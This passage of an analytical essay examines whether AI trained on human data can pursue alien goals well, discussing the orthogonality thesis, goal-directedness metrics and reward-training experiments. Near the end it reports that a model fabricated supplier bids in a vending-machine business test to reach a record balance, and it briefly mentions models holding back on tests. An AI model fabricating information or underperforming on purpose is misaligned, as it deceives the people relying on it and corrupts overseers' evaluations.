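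The controller could combine familiar movements quite well. When Tirinzoni and colleagues rewarded it for walking forwards with its arms in each of nine positions, such as one hand high and the other low, it earned 74% of the specialists' reward. A network more than ten times larger raised the average over the original 45 rewards from 61% to 72%. The controller still did poorly on tasks far from the recordings, including some movements on the ground. *BFM-Zero* (2025), which applied this kind of controller to a real humanoid robot, also lists as a limitation that the range and quality of its behaviour depend on the motions used in training.

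These results support a modest version of the rival claim, at least for controlling bodies. The human recordings supplied nearly all of the controller's competence, and more of it for some rewards than for others, rather than narrowing a controller that had been good at everything.

The analogy with language models is loose. The controller receives its aim as a single averaged list of numbers, and can't reason about it, write a program, or work through a plan before acting. A language model can do all of these to some extent, and the agents that wrote Brainfuck with the help of Python used such abilities to make up for working in an unfamiliar language. Text also describes things nobody does, while motion recordings contain only what someone did. For both reasons, a language model should cope better with a strange aim. However, the controller practised in a simulator for 30 million steps,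 including under random aims, while a base model practises only prediction.

The discriminator has no exact counterpart in a language model. Pretraining rewards only resemblance to people, which is like training the controller without the first term of its objective. Tirinzoni and colleagues found that removing that term made the controller worse at pursuing rewards. If the comparison holds at all, it suggests that a base model should be more tied to human habits than one that has also been trained to get results.

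### When the aim is a score or a secret

Program search removes the need to describe an aim in words. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. The score could be anything a computer can calculate, including the output of the neural network that reads a shop's accounts. In practice, people use such systems for mathematics and engineering problems, so the successes provide little evidence about alien aims.

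They could mislead a tester even if the aim were alien, because a long enough search can succeed with a poor proposer. Suppose random edits need 10,000 attempts to reach a given standard under either an ordinary evaluator or a strange one, while a language model needs 100 under the ordinary one and 2,000 under the strange one. Both searches succeed, but there is a competence skew, which is the drop in the model's advantage over random editing from a hundredfold to fivefold.

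In ARC-AGI-3, players have to infer the aim by playing, so a high score would be good evidence that a model can work out an aim nobody has told it. But the designers built the games so that people could solve them, and people do. The aims are therefore ones a person would think of after looking at the screen for a while, and a model limited to such aims could still get a perfect score.

### Having an ability and using it

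None of these experiments separates competence from inclination very well. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, offer a way to do it. They define goal-directedness as the share of its own ability that a model puts to use:

goal-directedness = (model's score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

The competence score has the same numerator, but divides by the best score anyone has achieved. The two are connected by a third quantity, which one could call ability:

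ability = (score with full use of its abilities − random score) / (best known score − random score)

competence = ability × goal-directedness

A model with a competence of 0.4 might have an ability of 0.8 and use half of it, or have an ability of 0.5 and use 80% of it. If competence falls when the aim becomes strange, either the ability or the share of it that the model uses could have fallen.

Everitt and colleagues estimate full use by breaking a task into parts and testing each part alone. In one task, a model had to pick two blocks and stack them into the tallest possible tower. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model could measure them as often as it liked, with a random error of about 10% each time. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers used its errors on that test to simulate thousands of towers built by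 someone who estimated every block with the same accuracy and stacked the two that seemed tallest. They took the average height of those towers as the score with full use.

Every model measured less carefully when the measuring was part of a larger task. In a harder task that combined measuring with building, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. None of the eight models was clearly using its full ability in the tasks that involved measuring, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped a little. The models ranked in roughly the same order from task to task, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait.

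Everitt and colleagues tested these models in early 2025 in one simple world of blocks, and newer models may well be more goal-directed. The method also assumes that a model can work out how the parts of a task fit together. If it can't, poor planning will look like low goal-directedness. The study used only ordinary aims, so it is unknown whether goal-directedness drops for strange ones.

### Designing a clean test

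The blocks would be a good starting point for testing this. In another of Everitt and colleagues' tasks, the model is given the blocks' heights and has to arrange the blocks into two towers that are as nearly equal in height as possible. A tester could add a second aim of making the towers' heights differ by as close to 1.7 centimetres as possible. Hardly anyone has wanted that difference for its own sake, whereas people often want things to be equal.

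The two aims are otherwise very similar. Both take one sentence to state. Five blocks can form two towers in 15 ways, and a simple program has to check all 15 for either aim. Both aims require the model to list arrangements, add up heights and choose the best arrangement, so the tester can measure those abilities once and estimate how well the model would do on each aim if it made full use of them.

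Suppose the model's ability was 0.9 for each aim, but its goal-directedness was 0.9 for equal towers and 0.5 for the odd difference. Its competence would be 0.81 for the first and 0.45 for the second. The gap of 0.36 would come entirely from how much of its ability the model used, and better prompting might close it. If instead goal-directedness was 0.9 for both aims and ability fell to 0.5 for the odd difference, the competence scores would be the same, but the model would be missing a skill.

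A height difference of 1.7 centimetres is only a mildly strange aim. For a stranger one, the tester could score the two heights with a small neural network that has random weights. The model would have to receive that aim as a program, so the tester should state the ordinary aim as a program of the same length. The tester should also check that the model understands each aim by showing it a few finished pairs of towers and asking which pair scores higher.

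One pair of aims proves little, because the two may differ in some hidden way. The tester would want dozens of pairs, in settings as different as block towers, shops and invented party games. Some of the strange aims should be widely discussed in the training data, like maximising paperclips, and others absent from it, so that the tester can tell whether an effect comes from an aim being rare or from it being strange.

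Frequency is the hardest thing to establish, since the developers of leading models seldom let outsiders search their training data. With small models, the tester can control it. Take two objectives, A and B, in some simple game. Train one model on records in which many players pursue A and few pursue B, and train a second model on records with the numbers exchanged. If c₁ and c₂ are the two models' competence scores, then

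skew = ½ × [(c₁(A) − c₁(B)) + (c₂(B) − c₂(A))]

Any difference in difficulty between A and B cancels out. For example, if the first model scores 0.8 on A and 0.5 on B, while the second scores 0.6 on A and 0.7 on B, the skew is ½ × (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.2. Using the first model alone would have given 0.3, because A happens to be easier. The taxi and chess experiments described earlier used networks small enough for this kind of training, so the test should be practical. But a small network trained on one game can't read an instruction or write itself a program, and those may be the skills that let a large model cope with strange aims.

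Large models may also refuse a strange aim. An assistant told to run a shop badly on purpose may decline, or stop to ask whether the user means it. If a model attempts the aim in 80 runs out of 100, with an average competence of 0.8, and refuses in the other 20, scoring each refusal as zero gives 0.64. That looks like a loss of skill when the model has lost none. Leaving the refusals out gives 0.8, but that could hide a weakness if the model mostly refuses the runs it would have failed. The tester should report the refusal rate and the competence in attempted runs separately, and repeat the refused runs with a prompt that explains why someone wants the strange result. Runs that the model abandons halfway need the same treatment. Everitt and colleagues excluded runs that went on too long, which was reasonable for a few runs by small models, but with a strange aim those runs might be the most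 informative.

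## What it costs to train for an objective the data left out

A model that pursues an unusual goal badly could still learn to do it well through further training. Developers already use outcome-based reinforcement learning to improve models at programming and mathematics. They could do the same for a goal that the pretraining data never mentioned, but the training might cost much more than it would for an ordinary goal.

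### Why a success has to happen before training can reward it

A typical round of reward training samples several responses to one prompt, then makes those scoring above the group's average more likely and those scoring below it less likely. If every response fails and scores zero, none is above average, and the model learns nothing about how to succeed.

If each response succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

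chance of at least one success in n samples = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance that one response succeeds | Chance of at least one success in 64 samples | Average number of samples per success |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | about 90% | 29 |
| 0.3% | about 17% | 333 |
| One in a million | about 0.006% | 1,000,000 |

As tasks get longer, they soon fall in the bottom row. A model that guesses on 20 choices with two options each gets them all right about once in a million attempts. Developers can sample far more than 64 responses, but at that rate even a million would have only a 63% chance of including a success, and a single success changes the parameters very little.

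Moderate differences in the starting rate matter much less. In the earlier example of a model that imitates a mixture of skilled and unskilled authors, the success rate was 36% for a common aim and 6% for a rare one. At 6%, 64 samples would include at least one success 98% of the time, so reward training should close a gap of this size with little compute.

Developers usually also penalise the model for moving far from its original behaviour. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, write the quantity to maximise as

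average of (reward / c) − D(new model, original model)

where D measures how much the model's probabilities have changed, and a smaller c makes the reward count for more. In principle, the best solution multiplies each response's original probability by e^(reward/c) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If c is 0.05 and only success earns a reward of 1, success gains a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million, over failure. A behaviour that began at one in a million would end at 99.8%. So the penalty need not rule out very unlikely behaviour. The obstacle is that training has to find the successes by sampling from the model as it is.

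### Measuring what a model leaves out

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a measure of how badly a model neglects good responses, which they call the coverage profile:

Cov_N(π‖π̂) = P[π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N]

Here x is a prompt, y is a response, π̂ is the model, and π is a reference source of responses, such as an expert. Suppose we draw a prompt, and then a response to it from the reference source. The profile is the probability that the model gives this response at most 1/N of the probability that the reference source gives it, so a low value is good.

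Suppose an expert gives a familiar response 90% of the time and an obscure one 10% of the time, while a model gives them 30% and 0.001% of the time, respectively. The model underweights the familiar response by a factor of 3 and the obscure one by 10,000. For N = 100, only the obscure response counts as neglected, so the coverage profile is 10%.

Chen and colleagues study best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the model and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing any parameters. They prove that if Cov_M is at most one half and N is at least 2M × ln(1/ε), best-of-N falls short of the expert's average score by at most Cov_M + ε, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the example, with M = 100 and ε = 0.01, 922 samples are enough to come within 0.11 of the expert's average score, whatever the scoring rule.

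Good coverage is also provably necessary, in a limited sense. For any model and expert, there is a scoring rule on which best-of-N falls short by at least half of Cov_2N. The proof uses a rule that rewards only responses the model produces too rarely. In the example, that rule would reward only the obscure response, which the model would hardly ever produce in 50 tries. A rule that rewarded either response would cause no trouble, because the model often gives the familiar one. So poor coverage guarantees failure on some objective, though not necessarily on the one a developer cares about.

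For reward training, the link is less certain. Chen and colleagues write that some form of coverage "is thought to be necessary", but they leave the minimal conditions open. They also assume that the pretraining data cover the task, meaning that good responses appear in the data with at least some minimum probability. Their main theorem concerns how well next-token prediction covers the data, and they concede there is little hope of covering a task that the data don't.

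The guarantee weakens as correct responses to a task become rarer in the data. If 10% of the responses are correct, the model's error on the task can be up to ten times its error in covering the data. If one in a thousand is correct, it can be up to a thousand times as large, so even a 1% error in covering the data guarantees nothing about the task. These are only upper bounds, and a model that recombines what it has learned could do much better.

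Coverage concerns responses, however, and the data can contain the right responses even if nobody had the objective in mind. A shopkeeper might charge $5.11 for the last item to make the total a prime number, but other shopkeepers charge $5.11 for ordinary reasons. An objective missing from the data is hard to reach by sampling only if the behaviour it requires is also rare.

Further training on common behaviour can make a model less likely to produce rare behaviour. Chen and colleagues trained a network to find paths through small graphs in which two of the layers offered a choice between an odd-numbered and an even-numbered node. The correct path followed one rule for choosing in 90% of the examples and the opposite rule in the other 10%. The network couldn't determine which rule applied. It covered both groups best partway through training, when it had learned them about equally well.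 After that, its predictions kept improving on average, but it gave less and less probability to the correct paths in the smaller group. A language model has an advantage over this network because an operator can state an unusual aim in the prompt.

### A film quotation and an equation

Clay and colleagues tested how much the starting rate matters by rewarding models for producing a single sentence, the film quotation comparing life to a box of chocolates. They used four models from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen family. The sparse reward paid only for responses that contained the whole sentence, with a deduction for extra text. The dense reward also paid for getting close, using edit distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another:

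dense reward = 1 − (edit distance / length of the longer text)

| Share of responses with the exact sentence | Before reward training | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2-7B learned to recite the same film quotation 99.9% of the time, though hardly anyone wants a model that does this. The goal didn't have to make sense to people, as long as the model already produced the sentence occasionally. Even so, training ran for about 40 steps with no visible progress before the model's score rose sharply.

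Qwen3-8B has the most parameters of the four, so it didn't fail because it was too small. It could presumably have repeated the sentence if a prompt had supplied it, so its 0% rate reflects what it tended to produce, not what it could produce. When Clay and colleagues first trained it on film quotations, a fifth of which were the target, its rate rose to 42.8%, and sparse reward then raised it to 100%.

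The dense reward gave Qwen3-8B partial credit but apparently no useful guidance toward the quotation. A likely reason is that most ordinary sentences are about equally far from the quotation letter by letter, and changing one letter at a time produces gibberish along the way. Edit distance also rewards a near miss almost as much as an exact match. The target has 68 characters including spaces, so a response with one wrong letter still earns 98.5% of the reward. Clay and colleagues suspect that this small difference is why some models that had already seen the sentence in training ended with fewer exact matches under dense reward than under sparse reward.

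They also tried a competition mathematics problem, which asks how many pairs of whole numbers x and y between −100 and 100 satisfy

12x² − xy − 6y² = 0

The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). The first bracket is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51, which makes 118. But both counts include x = y = 0, so the answer is 117.

Under sparse reward, only the correct answer, 117, earned anything. Under dense reward, a larger model read each solution and gave credit for five milestones, such as setting up the factors and noticing the double count. The milestones were worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, with more credit for later steps. The correct answer earned 1, and the near miss of 118 earned 0.6. Clay and colleagues deducted points for going round in circles or failing to present a final answer properly.

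Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem in 3.92% of attempts before reward training. Sparse reward raised this to 10.2%, and dense reward raised it to 92.2%. Some of its learned solutions combined steps differently from the worked solution Clay and colleagues used elsewhere in the experiment. The starting rate doesn't determine the outcome, because Qwen2-7B started slightly lower on the film quotation and still reached 99.9% under sparse reward.

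Clay and colleagues trained another version of the mathematics model to avoid the correct solution, so that it started at 0% correct. Under dense reward, its average score rose to about 0.6, but its rate of correct answers stayed at 0%. A response can earn at most 0.6 without the right answer, and the near miss 118 earns exactly that, so the model may have settled on 118.

They conclude that a dense and accurate reward can teach a model behaviour with "vanishing support" in the base model, and that the usual limits of reward training come from sparse rewards. Their results support a narrower claim, because every model that improved at exact success under dense reward had sometimes succeeded beforehand. A success rate of 3.92% is not vanishing, since 64 attempts at that rate would include at least one success 92% of the time. None of the models that started at 0% produced the exact sentence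 or the right answer under dense reward.

We may not learn much about unfamiliar aims from the failure of the suppressed mathematics model, because training a model to avoid an answer is different from never having shown it one. Qwen3-8B is a fairer example, as nobody had trained it to avoid the quotation, but edit distance was a poor partial score for it, and a better one might have worked. So dense reward can make rare successes common and can teach many of the steps towards a success that never occurs, but Clay and colleagues have no case in which it produced a first complete success.

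### How much exposure a rare setting needs

Researchers dispute whether reward training adds new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable, and nobody can check what the leading models had already learned from their pretraining data. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on computer-generated arithmetic problems. The same sums could appear in a story about zoo animals or one about schools. A solution counted as correct only if every step and the final answer were right.

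In their main test of rare settings, Zhang and colleagues pretrained models almost entirely on zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations. School problems made up 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the data, and all of them were the simplest kind, with two operations. The researchers then gave each model reward training on an even mix of zoo and school problems of every length.

Models failed to learn the longer school problems when their earlier training data contained no school problems, or only 0.1%. When the share was 1%, reward training succeeded even on school problems with 20 operations, though the model had previously seen only two-operation school examples. It could apparently combine the long chains of reasoning it had learned from zoo problems with the basic vocabulary of schools.

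The kind of school problems in pretraining mattered as well as the amount. When they covered the full range of lengths, 0.1% of the pretraining data was enough for the model to improve at school problems, even if reward training used only zoo problems. When the simplest school problems made up 1% of the pretraining data, reward training on zoo problems alone improved the model's performance on school problems only a little. About a tenth of the reward training had to use school problems before the model improved sharply.

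The models learned from 10 billion tokens, so one percent is roughly 100 million tokens about schools. Hardly any strange objective will ever have that much text written about it. The experiment can't show whether the threshold depends on the share of the data or the total amount, and a model with 100 million parameters and no general knowledge probably needs far more repetition than a large language model. The model also had to find the right number in both settings, so moving from zoos to schools meant learning new words. Moving from profit to primes would mean learning what counts as success.

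Difficulty mattered in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues pretrained another model on problems with 2 to 10 operations. It could sometimes solve problems with 11 to 14 operations, and reward training on those also helped it with problems of 15 to 20 operations, which it could almost never solve before. Starting reward training with problems of 17 to 20 operations led to little progress. A developer with a difficult, strange aim could therefore begin with easier versions of it, if any exist.

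### Knowing every step but never combining them

A goal missing from the training data may require only a new combination of familiar skills. Qu (2026) asks in *Primitives and Paths* whether two measurements taken before reward training can predict its result. One is how often the model produces a complete solution within a realistic number of attempts. The other is how reliably it performs each component skill when prompted for that skill alone.

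Which remedy to try depends on the results of these measurements. If the model already produces some complete solutions, reward training should make them more frequent. If it can do every component of a solution but never combines them, it may need worked examples of the combination or rewards for partial progress. If a component is missing, the model probably has to learn it before reward training can help much.

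Qu tested this with two operations on strings of five digits. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and operation G adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applying F and then G to 48215 gives 82154 and then 12154. Each problem required two to four operations, including both F and G, and a model earned a reward only if every step was correct. Qu gave three small models different initial training, then applied the same reward training to all of them.

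| Success on new problems, before → after reward training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Taught F, plus 300 worked combinations | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% | 0.5% → 40% |
| Taught F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| Taught F and G, plus 100 worked combinations | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| Taught F and G, plus 300 worked combinations | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

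After learning F and G separately, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly. None solved any new combinations before reward training, and two still solved none afterwards. A hundred worked combinations were enough for those two to solve some as well.

Gemma seemed to be an exception, as it went from 0% to 48% without any worked combinations. But Qu found in its training records that, before reward training, Gemma had already solved 6 of 2,000 practice problems at least once in 64 tries each. That could be as few as 6 successes in 128,000 attempts, but it was enough for reward training to build on. A developer who had tested Gemma only on the 150 new problems would have wrongly predicted that reward training would fail.

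Measuring components was less useful. Models that had learned G only from worked combinations almost always failed when asked to perform G alone, though they used it correctly inside some complete solutions. Qu concedes that the component measure hasn't yet been shown to predict anything that the rate of complete solutions doesn't. The experiment also used only small models and two trivial skills.

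Qu proposes a further test that would suit strange aims well. A tester gives the model the first t steps of a correct solution and measures H(t), how often it completes the rest. The improvement due to the head start is H(t) − H(0). If a model could run a prime-seeking shop successfully from noon but not from opening time, it would have many of the right skills and would mainly need help getting started.

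### Which strange objectives are cheap

How much training an objective takes depends on how often the model already succeeds by chance and on whether its failures earn useful partial scores. Neither depends directly on whether people care about the objective. A model needs little training to make a shop's daily takings a prime number, even if the reward gives nothing for near misses. A manager who ignores primes hits one on about one day in ten, so 64 simulated days would almost certainly include some successes to reinforce. Building two towers whose heights differ by 1.7 centimetres also takes little training, because a tester can score each attempt by how close it comes, and the model can already compare heights.

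The same objective can be easy or hopeless to train for, depending on how the reward is calculated. Suppose an operator wants the earlier shop, which sells between zero and nine of each of its thirty products in a day, to hit one exact combination of sales. If all 10³⁰ combinations are equally likely and only the exact one is rewarded, random sampling would almost certainly never find it. But if each correct product is rewarded separately, about three products will be right on an average day, and training can gradually improve the others. This partial score is easy to write because each product contributes separately and the operator knows the target.

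For other aims, someone has to work out what counts as progress. Clay and colleagues could write five milestones for the equation because they already had the solution. For an aim nobody has pursued, a developer might not know which early steps help, and a poorly designed partial score could train the model to stop at a near miss. Someone also has to produce worked examples, though a few hundred might be enough, as they were for Qu's models. A short program can produce them for prime takings by trying different final prices, but no such program exists for an aim that takes years of dealing with people.

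Objectives without any pattern do the most damage to a model's abilities. Clay and colleagues trained models on random rewards, much as if a random table had scored the responses and the model rarely repeated one. After 400 steps of this training on 100 mathematics prompts, the score of OLMo 3, an openly published model, on a test of school mathematics fell from 86% to about 32%, while its general knowledge and ability to follow instructions fell only slightly. Training on 10,000 prompts of several kinds damaged all three abilities. A Qwen model with strong mathematical habits did improve after training with random rewards on a narrow set of mathematics prompts, but Clay and colleagues attribute this to the model becoming more consistent at what it already did well.

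Competence skew is therefore most likely to survive reward training when an aim needs a long series of unusual actions, brings reward only at the end, and takes too long to practise. Running a company for twenty years has the last two features even when the aim is profit, so a developer could hardly train a model to do it by trial and error. But people have written about running companies for profit in great detail, including what they tried at each stage and how it turned out. A model asked to run a company for a purpose nobody has had would have to work out for itself which parts of that advice still applied.

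## Which version of the orthogonality thesis the evidence supports

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for at least four claims. If a language model needed an enormous amount of training before it could pursue a strange goal, that would be strong evidence against one of them but no evidence against another.

### Four claims under one name

The most modest claim is about what is possible:

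for every goal g, some possible agent is highly intelligent and pursues g

Arbital and Armstrong both defend this existence claim, but both exclude some goals from it. Armstrong excludes any goal so complicated that it would cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe. The random table that scores every possible set of a shop's accounts is such a goal. With 10³⁰ possible combinations of daily sales and one byte for each score, the table would fill a billion billion one-terabyte drives.

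Arbital's strong form adds that wanting something for its own sake makes it no harder to get. If people could work out how to obtain some result when aliens paid them enough, then, on the strong form, an agent that wanted the result for its own sake could be at least as good at obtaining it. This claim would be false if, for instance, an agent could keep wanting paperclips only by being too confused to notice that they are pointless, and the confusion also made it a worse planner. Because Arbital includes the difficulty of keeping a goal, the claim would also be false if agents found strange goals harder to keep than ordinary ones, even if each step towards those goals were easy.

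The construction claim, which Beren calls orthogonality in design, is that people can build an AI with any goal. Armstrong supports part of it by pointing to the range of goals among humans, who include saints, serial killers, "instinctive accountants" and conceptual artists. He argues that if people can build a human-level AI at all, they can build one with any goal that any person has ever had, if necessary by copying that person's brain in software. He concedes that his arguments make the general claim more likely but don't prove it.

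The switching claim, which Beren calls orthogonality at runtime, concerns a single finished machine:

some agent can pursue g well, for every goal g that it receives

This claim is worded almost like the existence claim, but the different word order changes its meaning. Every goal could have some capable agent that pursues it, even if no single agent could be given every goal. Readers of *Orthogonality is expensive* objected that the thesis had always been about which agents are possible, so the difficulty of switching an agent's goals was no argument against it. Beren agreed that he needed a different name for his subject and suggested "well factoredness".

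### What a successful model shows

For each of the five kinds of objective described earlier, the nearest evidence from systems trained on human data is different.

| Objective | Nearest evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Win at chess | Models that learned to play from recorded games | Existence and construction directly, and switching among familiar goals |
| Make as many paperclips as possible | Models that run a simulated business for profit | Existence and switching indirectly, through shared skills |
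| Make a shop's takings a prime number | Agents that write programs to get round unfamiliar means, and a model trained to recite one arbitrary sentence | Switching and construction indirectly |
| Raise a random neural network's score | A humanoid controller that accepts any reward function | Switching weakly, and not for language models |
| Score well on a random table | None | Nothing |

The existence claim depends least on evidence from language models. Armstrong imagines a designer with unlimited computing power that has some goal G and tries to design an efficient machine for achieving G in the real world. Anyone who denies the existence claim for G must hold that even this designer would fail. A working chess model confirms the claim for chess, but hardly anyone doubted that case, and a paperclip maximiser that worked badly wouldn't refute the claim for paperclips.

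Reward training provides the best evidence for the construction claim. Clay and colleagues trained a model to recite one film quotation nearly every time, an aim with no obvious human purpose. Tirinzoni and colleagues went further from human data by training a separate humanoid specialist from scratch for each of 45 rewards. But for language models, the evidence is much better for aims the model already achieves occasionally, because a model that never succeeds by chance may need a very large amount of training.

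To support the no-extra-difficulty claim, a model would have to do equally well at ordinary and strange goals of matched difficulty. The closest comparisons so far suggest the opposite. Models usually did worse when examples in the prompt swapped the labels for good and bad film reviews, and the humanoid controller earned almost no reward for spinning about one axis of its body. These results show added difficulty in particular systems, but they don't refute the claim, which requires only that some possible agent be free of that difficulty.

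Success with pretrained models bears most directly on the switching claim, which is also the claim that a failure of such a model could weaken most. The argument from breadth is an argument for that claim: because a model has succeeded at many goals, it could be competent at any goal. This reasoning depends on the goals developers have tried being a fair sample of all goals.

### Correlated scores and chosen benchmarks

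One defence of the fair-sample premise is that a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a single number for each model predicts its scores on 39 benchmarks quite closely. "Claudiness", a joking reference to Anthropic's Claude models, is the name for the main pattern in the scores that this number doesn't explain. In a related analysis, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between individual benchmarks and its overall index, ranging from 0.46 to 0.96. Pairs of benchmarks typically correlated at about 0.7 or 0.8.

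Some of this agreement follows from how Epoch AI made the comparison. Each benchmark contributes to the index, so it's bound to correlate with the index somewhat. Epoch AI also points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlation between benchmarks that cover a long period. Similarly, children's shoe sizes correlate with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better.

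A greater problem for the premise is that people chose the benchmarks. Epoch AI tries to collect benchmarks that are diverse and economically relevant. That is sensible for measuring useful capabilities, but it leaves out goals that nobody would pay for. The correlations show that competence is broad within the things people care about, which is consistent with the rival claim.

Adding strange goals to the collection might not help, because a correlation doesn't show whether models score equally well on two kinds of task. Suppose three models get the following scores.

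| Invented scores | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goals | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Strange goals of equal difficulty | 20 | 30 | 40 |

The correlation between the rows is 1, yet every model loses half its score when the goal becomes strange. An index like Epoch AI's would hide the loss in another way, because Epoch AI infers each benchmark's difficulty from the models' own results. If all the models did badly at strange goals, the index would record those goals as hard. A tester looking for competence skew therefore needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the models.

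A fairer sample would include goals that nobody had picked for being useful or interesting. A tester could generate short scoring programs at random, keep those on which a simple search does better than chance, and ask models to score well on them. The result would still depend on the programming language, since each language makes some goals shorter to write than others, but human taste would influence it much less.

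Even this sample would contain only goals that someone can write down. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) suggests that a language model might use internal distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. It argues that there are more possible distinctions than finite descriptions, though whether trained models use any of the indescribable ones is an open question. A researcher could still find such a distinction inside a model, label it, and measure its effects without knowing what it meant. A tester could then reward another model for writing text that strengthened the first model's internal signal for that distinction. Like the random neural network's score, this objective would be exactly defined, but nobody could explain what it meant.

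### Titanium cubes for pay

A philosophical argument might establish competence at strange goals if benchmarks can't. *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of someone who has to sell large numbers of titanium cubes to feed a family. Finding cubes boring wouldn't make this person stop, unless some other job paid enough. The person must be able to work out which actions lead to more cubes, and in a different mind the same calculations could control the actions directly, without any family or payment.

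The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some mind can work out how to make many cubes when it has a good enough reason.
2. Another mind could use the same calculations to choose its actions directly.
3. So some possible mind makes cubes for their own sake, with the same skill.

AI systems that act from learned habits may not contain separate cube calculations that an engineer could reconnect. That is a reason to doubt the second premise for these systems, but no rewiring is needed. If an employer permanently paid the cube-maker more than anyone else would, the two together would behave much like an agent that wanted cubes. A language model with a standing instruction to make cubes is a similar arrangement.

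When the skill is in doubt, the argument's weak point is its first premise. The argument says that a skill used for one motive could serve another, so the skill must already exist. This premise looks safe for titanium cubes, because people already know how to machine titanium and have written down how they do it. But suppose the goal is to raise a random neural network's rating of a shop's accounts, and a model does no better than chance when instructed to do this. Then there are no successful calculations for another mind to use. If the model instead had a competence of 0.3 under instruction, the argument would show that an agent could want high ratings for their own sake and have a competence of 0.3, but it would give no reason to expect 0.8.

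The argument is a good answer to people who think an intelligent machine would find strange goals too silly to pursue. It doesn't answer the rival claim that training on human data makes an AI competent only at pursuing human-like goals, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer it as an answer to that. They accept that any method of growing AIs makes some preferences easier to instil than others, but they treat this as separate from the orthogonality thesis. They expect current training methods to favour complex and weird preferences that nobody intended.

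The same supplement includes a dialogue between two birds whose species evolved to feel that a nest should contain a prime number of stones. If a developer trained a model on those birds' writing, prime totals would be an ordinary goal, and the model would probably have read a lot about how to reach them. So a skew towards human-like goals would come from the source of the data and needn't mean that prime totals are harder to want.

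A tester can apply the cube argument by instructing an ordinary model to pursue prime takings and measuring how well it does, since a model that wanted prime takings for their own sake could use the same skill. This avoids having to build such a model, which would be difficult and perhaps unwise. The test would underestimate that skill if the instructed model held back.

### Heylighen's case against the separation

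Francis Heylighen, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) that language models absorb human values together with human knowledge, and that the orthogonality thesis therefore doesn't apply to them.

His argument starts from the number of things an agent could do. If a chess game has about 60 turns with about 30 possible moves at each, there are 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. No computer could examine all of these and choose the best. Early AI researchers called this the frame problem. To get around it, an intelligent agent has to ignore almost everything, so it needs a guide to what is relevant.

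Heylighen argues that values provide this guide in animals. Evolution shaped both what animals notice and what they want, so a bitter taste is unpleasant and also predicts poison. Language models get their guide from human text. They go directly to continuations that people would find plausible, which depend on what the writers thought was good as well as what they thought was true.

Arbital takes nearly the opposite view, that a paperclip maximiser has to answer only factual questions, such as how many paperclips a given policy would produce. Heylighen would reply that there are far too many policies to ask about, so an agent without values to narrow them down would never finish. He thinks a model that judged everything by the number of paperclips could no longer tell what was relevant and would become worse even at making paperclips. It couldn't list the possible obstacles, which would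 include termites, sunspots and nesting birds.

He illustrates the point with a request to design a system that maximises paperclip production. Even if the model knew how to turn living tissue into paperclips, he writes, there is zero probability that it would propose human flesh as a raw material. He allows for a possible exception if the model has read discussions of Bostrom's thought experiment.

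This example concerns what a model would be inclined to suggest when nobody has asked for anything monstrous. A model may be very unlikely to suggest a plan that it could carry out well on request. Heylighen's own discussion of misuse relies on this difference between inclination and ability. He notes that users may ask for help with bombs, blackmail or breaking into computers, and that developers have to train models to refuse. That training would be unnecessary if models could use the knowledge in human text only for good purposes. He also describes language models as having no goals of their own and serving their users' goals, which sounds a lot like switching.

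The argument is too optimistic even as an account of what an AI is inclined to do. Heylighen thinks criminal plans are highly unlikely to appear in the training texts, but people have described successful frauds as well as condemned them. In the vending-machine test, Claude Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids on the way to its record balance, which was an unethical but plausible step towards profit.

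The frame problem also gives Heylighen less support than he needs. He defines values broadly, as any criteria that consistently make some options preferable to others. An agent does need such criteria, but they don't have to be the moral values of the people who supplied its data. A chess program avoids examining 10⁸⁸ sequences by estimating which positions are likely to lead to a win, and a program for losing chess could use different estimates. The goal of getting prime totals would itself give a shop manager reason to attend to the last price of the day.

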